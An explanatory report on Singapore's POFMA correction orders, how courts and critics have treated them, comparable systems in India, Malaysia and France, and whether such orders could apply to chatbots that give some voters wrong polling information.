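# Correction orders for online falsehoods and whether they could apply to chatbot answers

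## What a correction order is, and how a chatbot's answer differs from a post

A correction order is a legal order to publish a notice that a statement is false, or to publish the correct facts. Some governments can issue these orders against online statements. The most developed power belongs to ministers in Singapore, under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA). The Act applies to "material" that contains a false statement of fact. Its examples of material are a message, a post, an article, a speech, a picture, and video or sound recordings (Singapore Statutes Online, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, 2019).

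Chatbots fit that list awkwardly because a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes a new answer for each person who asks. One falsehood can therefore exist in thousands of versions, each with a single reader. Whether a correction order could apply to it depends partly on the law's wording and partly on how the software works.

### What the order does and does not do

Unlike removal or blocking, a correction order can leave the falsehood in place. Gov.sg's *Additional Clarifications* confirms that the recipient of the basic POFMA order need not take down or edit the post, and that the order imposes no criminal sanction. Removal takes the statement down, but people who have already read it may never learn that it was wrong. Blocking is blunter, because internet access providers must cut off a whole page or site for users in the country. Under POFMA, it is mainly for cases where someone has ignored an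 earlier order.

A fine punishes the speaker and usually depends on fault. POFMA makes it an offence to spread a falsehood while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is false and likely to harm one of the public interests the Act lists. A company convicted of this offence ordinarily faces a fine of up to S$500,000. A correction order requires no fault, so someone who repeated a falsehood in good faith can receive one, and risks a fine only by disobeying it. It also differs from damages, which compensate the person whom the falsehood hurt. The recipient of a correction order bears the cost of complying but doesn't have to compensate anyone.

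More than one of these remedies can apply to the same statement. A POFMA order does not affect any other legal claim over that statement, and some of the Act's removal orders can also require a correction notice.

### POFMA's directions

An order under POFMA is called a "direction". A minister decides on one and the POFMA Office, a government unit, issues it. The "subject statement" is the false statement that a direction identifies. Several directions go to an "internet intermediary", meaning the provider of a service that gives users access to third-party material, such as a social network or a search engine. Some apply only to "prescribed" companies, meaning those designated in regulations. The table is based on the text in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2019) and the glossary in the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026*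 (2026).

| Direction | Who receives it | What it requires | Whom the notice reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction | The person who communicated the falsehood | Publish a correction notice, online and sometimes in a newspaper; the original may stay up | Whomever the direction specifies; often readers of the original, since it can require a notice beside every copy |
| Stop Communication Direction | The person who communicated the falsehood | Make the statement unavailable to users in Singapore | A specified group, if the direction also requires a notice |
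| Targeted Correction Direction | The internet intermediary whose service carried the falsehood | Show a correction notice on that service | Users in Singapore who access the material from then on; a prescribed company may also have to notify those it knows saw it earlier |
| Disabling Direction | The internet intermediary whose service carried the falsehood | Disable access to the material in Singapore | A specified group, if the company is a prescribed one and the direction also requires a notice |
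| General Correction Direction | Prescribed intermediaries, newspapers, broadcasters, telecom companies and other prescribed persons | Carry a correction notice | All users or readers of the service, or a specified group, whether or not they saw the falsehood |

A sixth type, the Account Restriction Direction, stops fake or bot-run accounts from using a platform to reach people in Singapore. It involves no correction and comes up little in the rest of this report.

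On its page about the Act, the POFMA Office describes corrections as the primary tools and reserves the two removal directions for more serious cases. In practice, there had been 146 Correction Directions and no removal directions by July 2026.

The difference between a Targeted and a General Correction Direction matters a lot for chatbots. A Targeted Correction Direction sends a notice to the people who saw the falsehood. *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021) describes a case from October 2021. The activist Jolovan Wham had not complied with a Correction Direction about a tweet, and the minister then ordered that Twitter alert users who had seen it. A General Correction Direction can send the notice to everyone on the service, including people who never saw the false claim, so nobody has to work out who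 read it.

### When a minister can issue one

All five directions in the table have the same two conditions. Someone must have communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister must consider it in the public interest to issue the direction. What counts as communicating is a separate question for chatbots. A statement is false under the Act if it is false or misleading, in whole or in part, on its own or in context. A minister can act on a statement even if its author has since amended or deleted it.

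The second condition rests on the minister's judgment. In an answer to a parliamentary question, MDDI (2024), Singapore's digital ministry, explained that the decision falls to the minister whose field the falsehood concerns, who looks at its nature, its context and the harm to the public. The Act treats a step as being in the public interest if it is "necessary or expedient" for any of these purposes:

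- the security of Singapore;
- public health, public finances, public safety or public tranquillity;
- friendly relations with other countries;
- preventing influence on the outcome of a presidential, general or by-election, or of a referendum;
- preventing incitement of hatred or ill-will between groups;
- preventing a loss of public confidence in the government or another state body.

The list is not exhaustive, and "expedient" is a low standard that a false closing time for polling stations would very probably meet. The election item concerns influence on the *outcome*, and a mistake that kept a few voters of every party at home might not change the result. A minister could still rely on public confidence in the running of the election, or on the fact that the list is not exhaustive.

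### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot uses a language model, a very large set of numbers tuned by training on text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could follow. Software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

Suppose the text so far is "Polling stations close at", and the model gives a probability of 97% to "8", 2% to "6" and 1% to everything else. Nearly all users will read 8, but about one in fifty will read 6. Since each new word depends on the words before it, the rest of that answer is likely to build on the mistake, perhaps by advising the user to leave work early. Nobody at the company wrote or chose the wrong sentence. Text that comes from random draws like this is usually called stochastic output, and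 it means the same question can get different answers.

That description is incomplete, because many chatbots search the web before answering. The software copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, which shifts the probabilities towards what those pages contain. This generally helps. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten American states. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. They think this is probably because the model had not searched.

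But a search can also return an outdated page. Arizona voters whose ballot signature does not match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, but five of the six models gave the older deadline of five *business* days. The shared error suggests poor source material more than chance. Some companies now supply their chatbots with official data directly. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT has since October given American users deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials.

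The model's input also includes the user's earlier messages and, on many services, the user's location and stored memory from past chats. Two people who type the same question may therefore give the model quite different input and get different answers.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the question is framed. In Utah, mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identity number, but a voter who leaves it blank does not lose the vote, because officials can check the signature instead. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. The test used no memory or earlier conversation, so it probably understates how much answers vary among real users. A group at MIT is studying that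 variation, but the researchers think it is too early to draw definite conclusions about bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### How often the answers are wrong

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that a smaller share of answers, 5.9%, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the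 wrong day.

Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from the website and found them similar.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested models in June and found that 12% of answers to ordinary questions in English were outdated or inaccurate, close to NPR's figure, compared with 18% in Spanish. They chose states with recent rule changes, where models are most likely to make mistakes, so these figures are not national averages. They also asked each question only once per model in each language. In an error much like a wrong closing time, Meta's model twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of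 3 November.

Other tests give very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers early in 2026. Many of the later answers were incomplete, and some of Google's were only lists of links, which leaves less room for error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. In October 2026, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for the Washington Post and found frequent mistakes, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots made these mistakes even though the companies had partnerships with suppliers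 of election data.

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. It is easier to state a registration deadline correctly than to list every candidate on a local ballot. Researchers also disagree about whether an omission counts as an error.

The problem extends beyond elections. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. According to a report on the study by ASIS, an association of security professionals, 20% had major accuracy problems. The assistants ran on models that are now more than a year old, so the 45% is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate.

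### The polling-hours example

The chapters that follow use one invented case. In a national election, polling stations close at 8 p.m. In the days before the vote, 200,000 voters ask the same chatbot when polls close. It gives 98% of them the right time and tells the other 2%, or 4,000 people, that they close at 6 p.m. The 2% error rate is an assumption. It is lower than most of the rates above, which seems fair for such a simple question.

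The 4,000 answers are worded differently. One reads "Polls close at 6 p.m." Another reads "You have until six this evening, so try to go before dinner." A voter who has mentioned finishing work at half past six reads that it will be too late by then and that postal voting would have been the better choice, but this answer contains no closing time.

When a person falsely posts "Polls close at 6 p.m." on a social network and 4,000 people see it, the post has one author, one text and one address. The network can count its views, and often knows which accounts they came from. A Correction Direction can go to the author and a Targeted Correction Direction to the network, and the notice can appear next to the post. Even then, the notice may reach fewer readers than the falsehood did. In Leader of the Opposition's *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website* (2023),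 a minister replies that the aim is to reach at least as many, but concedes that this is often difficult.

The chatbot's error has no public web address, and only one person sees each version of it. If the company keeps logs of conversations, it could search them for the 4,000, but nobody outside the company can. There is also no fixed statement to correct, since a voter who asks a second time will probably read 8 p.m. If someone posts a screenshot of the wrong answer, that screenshot is an ordinary post, but it is only one copy of the error.

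An election official might not find the error even after checking the chatbot. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an official who asks ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and would need to ask around 150 times to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the official and the voters are equally likely to get the wrong answer. If the wrong time comes from an old web page about one district, or from something in voters' earlier conversations, an official asking from a fresh account in the capital could keep getting the correct time, 8 p.m., indefinitely.

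## How Singapore has used its directions, and how they were challenged

By 1 July 2026, ministers in Singapore had used POFMA in 92 cases. The POFMA Office counts 146 Correction Directions, 39 Targeted Correction Directions and 5 General Correction Directions. Ministers had not used the two removal directions or the Account Restriction Direction. Directions outnumber cases because the same claim often appears in several posts, and each post can get its own direction.

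But the same count includes five orders to internet access providers to block a site in Singapore, and three orders to platforms to cut off a page. Ministers have also named 27 "declared online locations", which are sites or pages that carried, within six months, at least three different falsehoods that were all subject to directions. The operator of a declared location must tell visitors about the declaration and can't carry paid content there.

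Goh (2024) reviewed every order up to June 2024 for the Straits Times in *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, and counted 113 Correction Directions, 20 Targeted Correction Directions and 5 General Correction Directions. The official totals two years later include 33 more Correction Directions and 19 more Targeted ones, but no more General ones. Ministers therefore went from ordering a platform to notify readers about once for every six corrections to doing so more than once for every two. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people are refusing to comply, because one refusal can lead to several such orders.

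Ministers have almost certainly used the Act in more cases since the pandemic than during it. There were 38 cases between the start of 2020 and March 2023, 21 of them about Covid-19. The 54 cases outside that period fall either in the last three months of 2019 or in the 39 months after March 2023, a period as long as the pandemic one.

Goh found that permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head the ministries, issued 20 Correction Directions in place of ministers during the 2020 general election campaign. Goh also found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after a post, although the most common gap was one day. A false poll closing time that appeared on the eve of a vote would need an order within hours. The falsehoods appeared most often on Facebook, with 110 orders, and individual websites, with 44, and no chatbot is on the list.

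### Four cases

Brad Bowyer, a member of the opposition Progress Singapore Party, received the first direction on 25 November 2019, less than eight weeks after the Act came into force. In a Facebook post, he had questioned the independence of Temasek and GIC, Singapore's state investors, and criticised some of their investments. The finance minister, Heng Swee Keat, ordered a correction, and the government denied that it influences the investors' individual business decisions. Bowyer put up the notice with a link to the government's version of the facts, and his post stayed online.

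In February 2024 a minister sent orders to an author and a platform at the same time. Chee Soon Juan, who leads the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, had posted a video on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to Mothership, a Singapore news site, the national development ministry objected to Chee's claim that the government had rejected the idea of flats for multigenerational families. The claim referred to a reply that the public housing board had sent to a newspaper reader. The board had written that it must balance flat size against supply, but also that it would keep building five-room and "three-generation" flats. The ministry complained that Chee had mentioned only the first half.

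Chee received a Correction Direction, and TikTok received a Targeted Correction Direction for the copy of the video on its service. Goh found that a platform usually receives its order only after the author has failed to comply for about a day, but here the minister didn't wait to see whether Chee would comply. Chee posted the notice on 22 February, "categorically" rejected the government's interpretation and talked of going to court. Readers could then see the video, the correction and Chee's objection, which is roughly what the government says the system is for.

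East Asia Forum is described by the South China Morning Post as a commentary website based at the Australian National University in Canberra. On 18 August 2023 it published "A spate of scandals strikes Singapore", by Chan Ying-kit of the National University of Singapore. Indranee Rajah, a minister in the Prime Minister's Office, ordered a correction on 13 September. Martens (2023), in *POFMA order issued to East Asia Forum over commentary*, reports the office's view that Chan was free to express opinions but that the article contained false statements about the independence of the anti-corruption bureau and the prime minister's approach to "certain matters". The POFMA Office (2023) required notices above the article, on the site's main page, above the Facebook post that shared the article, and on the Facebook page.

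East Asia Forum instead put the government's response in the comment section, Mothership (2023) reports. Three days after the direction, the communications ministry (then MCI, now MDDI) ordered internet providers to block the site. It promised to lift the block if the site complied in full. The day the block was ordered, Rajah also ordered Meta to show a notice to Facebook users in Singapore who had opened the post or opened it later (POFMA Office, 2023).

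On 20 September East Asia Forum asked the minister to cancel the direction, explaining that it had removed the article everywhere at Chan's request. Chan had also apologised publicly. The minister cancelled the direction, and MCI had the block removed. Nobody had decided that the article was accurate. The direction had not required the site to remove the article, but the article was gone within about a week, and the official count of removal directions was still zero. East Asia Forum received another direction in January 2025. It did not comply after three reminders, and MDDI had the site blocked again, while Rajah sent Targeted Correction Directions to Meta, LinkedIn and X.

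The Online Citizen, an independent news site, has received many directions, including one on 23 March 2026. According to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods* (2026), the law minister, Edwin Tong, objected to false statements about the appointment of the Attorney-General in an article and two social media posts of 9 March. The order required the site's editor, Terry Xu, and a company, Miao Yi Infotech, to publish notices on The Online Citizen's websites, on its Facebook and Instagram pages, on another website that carried the article, and in the Straits Times. Xu and the company had to pay for the newspaper notice, which would reach people who had never seen the article. The order came two weeks after publication, when most readers have usually moved on.

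### How to challenge a direction

A recipient must first ask the minister to change or cancel the direction. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court. Chief Justice Menon (2021) explained the limits of that appeal in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General*, the Court of Appeal's first ruling on the Act. The High Court can set a direction aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible.

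A recipient cannot appeal on the ground that the correction was unnecessary. Someone who accepts that a sentence was wrong, but thinks the minister had no good reason to act on it, would have to try ordinary judicial review. The court would then consider only whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the minister was right.

The direction also stays in force during the appeal, unless the recipient makes an initial case that compliance is technically impossible. The SDP, for example, received three directions on 14 December 2019, lost in the High Court on 5 February 2020, and waited until 8 October 2021 for a partial win in the Court of Appeal. The 2020 general election took place between the two rulings.

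By June 2024, Goh reports, ministers had received 17 applications to vary or cancel directions. Three asked only for a variation because the recipient couldn't comply for technical reasons, and ministers granted all three. Of the 14 requests to cancel a direction, only East Asia Forum's succeeded. Eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants went to court. Judges dismissed six of the appeals and one appellant withdrew. The SDP won in part, and the government then issued a fresh direction. By then, no recipient had persuaded a minister that a statement was true, and only one had persuaded a court that any part of a direction was wrong. This could mean that ministers choose their cases carefully, or that the grounds for challenge are too narrow for most complaints.

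### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2021

The ruling covered two disputes. The Online Citizen had reported allegations by a Malaysian group, Lawyers for Liberty, about a brutal method of execution in Singapore's Changi Prison. The SDP had written that foreigners were displacing Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians. Menon set out five questions for a court that reviews a direction:

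1. What did the minister mean by the subject statement?
2. Does the publication contain that statement, as at least "an appreciable segment or a particular class" of its potential audience in Singapore would understand it?
3. Would a reasonable person take the statement as a representation of fact?
4. Is it false or misleading?
5. Did the recipient communicate it in Singapore, where a single user is enough?

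The author's intention doesn't matter at any stage. If a publication has several reasonable readings and one of them is false, a minister can act on that one. Unlike courts in some defamation cases, the court doesn't look for a single correct reading. A merely theoretical reading is not enough, and the court should go by the impression the text makes, without fine legal analysis.

The SDP's appeal shows how much this can matter. The party's article referred to "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals losing their jobs. The minister's subject statement was that job losses among local professionals had been increasing, which the court took to mean that the number of people losing their jobs had been increasing. The SDP argued that a proportion is not a number. It lost because the court thought enough readers would have taken the sentence to mean that the number was rising, which was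 false.

The SDP won on the part of the direction that concerned a chart showing falling employment of "local" professionals. The minister had taken "local" to cover both citizens and permanent residents. But the post around the chart spoke of "home-grown Singaporean talent", so the court concluded that readers would think only of citizens. The post therefore did not contain the statement that the minister had identified, and the court set that part of the direction aside. A court can't uphold a direction by finding a different falsehood in the text, according to Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a summary on the judiciary's website. The recipient has to know which claim to answer, and only the minister can decide which one is worth correcting. The judgment's main constraint on ministers is that they must specify exactly which reading of someone's words they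 are correcting, though they may choose an unflattering one.

The Online Citizen lost its challenge completely. It argued that it had only reported Lawyers for Liberty's allegations, without endorsing them. But the Act covers anyone who communicates a false statement, including by repeating someone else's claim. After the ruling, the home affairs ministry stressed that the site had not tried to prove any of the allegations (MHA, 2021).

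Two High Court judges had disagreed about whether the minister or the recipient of a direction bears the burden of proof. In the SDP's case, Justice Ang Cheng Hock put it on the minister, partly because free speech is the constitutional starting point and partly because a minister has far more information than most authors. The judge in The Online Citizen's case put it on the recipient. The Court of Appeal adopted a softer version of the second view. The recipient must first show "a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion" that a ground of appeal applies, which means producing some material that might turn into an arguable case. The minister must then produce evidence in reply, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right, without deferring to the minister's view of the facts.

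News reports often shorten this to "the burden is on the person who made the statement", which makes the rule sound harsher than it is. Menon called the first requirement "not a high bar". It would still be hard to meet for someone whose claim concerns what happens inside a prison or a ministry, where the government holds nearly all the evidence. Menon answered that the minister must state in the direction the basis for calling a statement false, so the recipient at least has specific reasons to dispute. That basis can consist solely of officials' own knowledge, as it did in the prison case.

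The court also held that the Act is constitutional. It accepted, despite the government's objection, that the constitution protects a statement until a court finds it false. But it found that a Correction Direction does not restrict free speech, because the author can leave the original up, keep arguing for it and tell readers about a pending challenge. For much the same reason, the court rejected The Online Citizen's argument that the order forced it to speak against itself. The court added that even if the Act did restrict speech, Parliament could reasonably think the restriction necessary for public order.

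### What the Jom case adds

In the 2021 case, the judges worried that a minister might act on a reading that an author neither intended nor believes. Menon suggested, without deciding the point, that such an author might object by publicly and clearly disavowing that reading.

In July 2023, the online magazine *Jom* wrote about two ministers renting state-owned houses on Ridout Road. Ministers responded with two directions, which *Jom*'s publisher challenged in *The Inquiry Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another matter* (Thean, 2023). One direction identified two statements. The first was that Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean had not answered questions about conflicts of interest, beyond a remark about observing the spirit of the ministers' code. The second was that the state land agency had spent more than S$1 million on renovations because ministers would be the tenants. *Jom* published the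 correction notice and, a day after the direction, added a note saying it had not meant either statement. The other direction concerned a passage about whether Instagram had blocked a post for users in Singapore.

The High Court dismissed both appeals. According to Legal Wires' *The Inquiry Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another matter [2023] SGHC 247*, the judge looked at the article as it stood when the ministers acted, and a later clarification did not undo what readers had already seen. If that is right, a clarification might help an author who publishes it before the minister acts, but it is of little use once a direction has arrived. The case moved faster than the SDP's, but the judgment still came on 6 September, 52 days after the directions, which is longer than many election campaigns.

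In an essay about losing the case, a writer for Jom partly accepted the criticism of its journalism and agreed that the magazine should have described Teo's reply better. But the writer was not convinced that a legal order was necessary, saying the magazine would have published a letter to the editor or considered a request for an amendment. The grounds for appeal do not include the objection that an order was unnecessary.

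### The critics' case and the government's reply

The most basic objection is that ministers judge claims about their own government. The Ridout Road directions, for example, concerned the conduct of cabinet members. The Workers' Party, whose MPs all voted against the law in 2019, wants the courts to approve directions on substantive grounds. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the Straits Times that part of the danger was that someone less scrupulous might hold the power in future. Chong favours independent fact-checkers.

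Critics also point to who receives the orders. By June 2024, three recipients accounted for 60 of the 163 orders of all kinds in Goh's review. Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review and other anti-government pages, had received 27, The Online Citizen and its successor, Gutzy Asia, 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the opposition Reform Party, 12. Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies saw public support for the pandemic orders, but observed that false statements appear all over the internet while the government generally acts against prominent politicians and activists. She took this as a sign that the government recognises their influence.

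These figures show that government critics receive a large share of the orders, but they don't show that ministers apply the law unevenly. People who criticise a government make more claims about it, and some of these recipients kept repeating similar claims. A fair test would compare their claims with false statements of similar reach by the government's supporters, and see how many of those led to a direction. Goh's review can't settle this because it covers only the orders that ministers issued.

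The evidence for a chilling effect is even harder to interpret. Jeyaretnam complied with every order and kept posting, and the SDP complied while saying publicly that it disagreed. Leong Mun Wai of the Progress Singapore Party removed a post after a direction and in February 2024 resigned as the party's secretary-general to "take responsibility". Alton Chua of Nanyang Technological University thought ministers had been measured in their use of the law, but couldn't tell whether they had spared academics or academics had started to censor themselves. East Asia Forum's withdrawn article makes self-censorship plausible. Counts of orders don't include the people who would be most affected, those who decided not to write anything.

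People who defy a direction can also face criminal charges. In October 2026 the activist Kokila Annamalai contested a charge of defying a Correction Direction. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes the trial as the first of its kind. After receiving the direction, Annamalai had published an article explaining the refusal to comply. The court's argument that a correction leaves people free to speak is less reassuring to someone who objects to publishing the notice at all.

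The government's main reply is that the original post stays up. Its spokespeople told the Straits Times that a discerning reader can read both versions and decide, and that the courts have the final say on whether a direction was correct. The law minister told Parliament in 2019 that the new law was narrower than existing powers to remove online material, which people could challenge only through judicial review, not by direct appeal. Ministers sometimes try persuasion before issuing a direction. Before the 2021 order to Jolovan Wham, the home affairs ministry had written to nine people and pages about similar posts, and eight apologised or corrected their posts.

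These replies answer part of the criticism. A correction is milder than removal because the post stays up, and the Court of Appeal decides for itself whether a statement is false. But the court's "final say" covers what a statement means, whether it is true and whether it was communicated. It doesn't cover the choice of whom to correct, which is the source of the worry about opposition figures. It also comes too late to help someone in the middle of an election campaign.

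### The AI-generated videos of January 2026

Ministers can also choose to do nothing. On 17 January 2026, a YouTube video, apparently made with AI, presented Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's resignation as certain. MP Fadli Fawzi asked why nobody had received a Correction Direction.

In its answer of 5 March, MDDI (2026) linked the video to accounts that had published many AI-generated videos with invented claims about Singapore's politics and foreign policy. It gave three reasons for not using POFMA. It said that people in Singapore would clearly see that the stories were made up, that the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao and the broadcaster CNA had already reported the government's statement about them, and that YouTube had used its rules against misinformation and spam to remove most of the videos and accounts that the government knew of. The ministry acknowledged that similar videos had since reappeared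 and said it would work with platforms to investigate them.

These reasons are practical, not legal. The ministry called the claims fabricated and the videos were available in Singapore, so the decision depended on whether a direction was in the public interest. Under the 2021 test, a minister can act even when only a particular class of viewers would misinterpret a statement, and Menon allowed that this class might be people more inclined to believe it. The reasons would apply poorly to the polling-hours example, because a closing time of 6 p.m. looks plausible and no newspaper could have reported an error that officials hadn't yet found.

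Another MP, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before it decides that they are obviously fake. On 6 May MDDI (2026) replied that POFMA covers deepfakes and that no single factor determines whether the government steps in. It accepted that some people are less confident in telling fact from falsehood online, and mentioned workshops for older people on AI-generated misinformation. It did not say whether it had tested the videos on anyone.

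## Who may declare a statement false in other systems of correction

Under POFMA a minister decides that a statement is false, and a court examines the decision only if the recipient appeals. Other countries have given the decision to a judge, a regulator or a government unit, or have avoided it by letting the person affected reply.

| System | Who decides that a statement is false | What can follow | Position in late 2026 |
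|---|---|---|---|
| India's fact-check rule, 2023 | A unit of the central government | A platform that keeps the post up can lose its legal immunity | A court struck it down in 2024; the government's appeal is pending |
| Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act, 2018 | A court, sometimes after hearing only the government | Prison, fines, removal | Repealed |
| France's election procedure, 2018 | A judge | Removal, or other steps to stop the spread | In force, with one case by July 2026 |
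| Singapore's Protection from Harassment Act | A judge | Correction notices, removal | In force |
| Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, 2025 | A commissioner | Removal, account restrictions, a right to reply | In force for five harms, which do not include falsehoods |
| Australia's misinformation bill, 2024 | Platforms, under a regulator's supervision | Fines for platforms with inadequate systems | Abandoned |
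| Right of reply in Europe | Nobody has to | The publisher carries the reply | In force in many countries |

Most of these systems try to get false statements taken down. Orders to publish a correction, like Singapore's, are unusual.

### Governments

In April 2023 the Indian government amended its rules for online platforms. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, social media companies had to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. The unit could not order a correction, but a company that failed to remove a flagged post would lose its legal immunity for what its users post, as the law firm Majmudar & Partners (2024) explains. Few companies would take that risk for one user's post.

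The comedian Kunal Kamra and two press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where the two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice Patel found the rule vague and disproportionate. Verdictum reports that Justice Gokhale would have upheld it because, in her view, a company would lose its immunity only over information that also fell under one of the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech. Her reading would have protected posts that were merely wrong, but a company would have had to work out which flagged posts those were, and deleting all of them would have been safer.

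While the case was pending, the government promised not to set up the unit and extended that promise 11 times, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024). It set up the unit on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court halted it the next day (JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns*, 2024). So nobody knows what the unit would have flagged under the rule, or how quickly.

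A third judge, Justice Chandurkar, broke the tie on 20 September 2024 and struck the rule down. BOOM's *Bombay HC Strikes Down Centres Plan For Fact-Check Unit* (2024) reports his findings that the words "fake or false or misleading" were undefined, that the rule went beyond the Act under which the government had made it, and that citizens have no right to receive only true information, so the state has no such right to protect. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* adds the most relevant objection here, that the rule made the government the final judge of "fake news" about itself.

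The government appealed the Bombay ruling. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the ruling in the meantime (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue'*). When the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government replied "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire. The appeal was still pending in July, when the government asked the court to hear it with several cases about the government's wider powers to have content taken down (The Tech Trace, *Edition 34*).

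Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of April 2018 left courts to decide whether a statement was false, but it favoured the government. Spreading fake news carried up to six years in prison. Anyone affected by a publication could ask a court to order its removal, and the court could hear the request without the author present. The author could normally contest the order afterwards, but not if the government had obtained it on grounds of public order or national security.

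The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had accused the police of responding slowly to a shooting. During that spring's election campaign, police also investigated Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, under the Act for alleging that someone had sabotaged a plane before a campaign flight. After Mahathir won, the upper house, where the old governing coalition still had a majority, blocked the first attempt to repeal the Act, but a second succeeded in December 2019. In 2021 a later government briefly revived a similar offence by emergency ordinance, covering claims about Covid-19 and the emergency.

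### Judges

In France, a judge decides, and only around elections. From three months before the month of a national or European election until the vote is over, a prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest can ask a Paris court to stop a false claim from spreading online. The judge must rule within 48 hours.

The conditions are strict, partly because the Constitutional Council tightened them when it approved the law in 2018. The claim must be manifestly false or misleading, which excludes opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and exaggerations. It must also present a manifest risk to the fairness of the vote, and its spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated, for example through paid promotion or bots. If a chatbot told 4,000 voters the wrong closing time by accident, the conditions would not be met because the spread would not be deliberate.

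The French government's *Étude d'impact* (2026), an assessment of a new bill, reports only one use of the procedure by July 2026. In that case, two left-wing politicians asked the court to have a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, removed. He had tweeted on 1 May 2019 that people had attacked a Paris hospital and assaulted its staff. Demonstrators had entered the grounds, some of them apparently to escape tear gas, but they had not attacked the intensive care unit or injured the staff.

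The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2019) rejected the request on three grounds. The tweet exaggerated a real event, so it was not manifestly false. There was no evidence that anyone had promoted it artificially. The press had disputed it immediately, so voters could form their own view. The politicians had brought the case against Twitter's French subsidiary, which only sold advertising. The case could continue only because the Irish company that ran the service joined voluntarily.

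The ruling came one day after the hearing but seven days after the summons. The law firm Seban & Associés points out in *Fake News* (2019) that a court faces no penalty for missing the 48-hour deadline. Delacroix reports in *France's anti-fake news law fails test over interior minister's false claims* that the politicians told the news site Mediapart they had at least shown that the law "serves no purpose".

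The French government's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026) would extend the procedure to all elections and add a similar one outside election periods, for falsehoods that threaten national security or the working of state institutions. It would also allow the deadline, now fixed by statute, to be set by decree. The orders would still aim to stop a claim from spreading and would not require anyone to publish the correct facts.

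In its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), the official legal opinion on the bill, the Conseil d'État approves of the bill's safeguards but doubts that the new procedure will work well, because even a fast ruling may come too late and the applicant must prove the case in a hurry. Other routes are slower. The impact study puts the average removal case at about seven months, although its tables give 2.4 months for first rulings in 2024 and 7.7 months for appeals.

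*« Dérive autoritaire »* (Clavier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the French government persuaded the Senate to let an administrative authority, without waiting for a judge, block social media content that calls for violence and looting. Senators on the left called this an authoritarian drift. The measure concerns incitement, which an official can often recognise without checking whether a statement is true.

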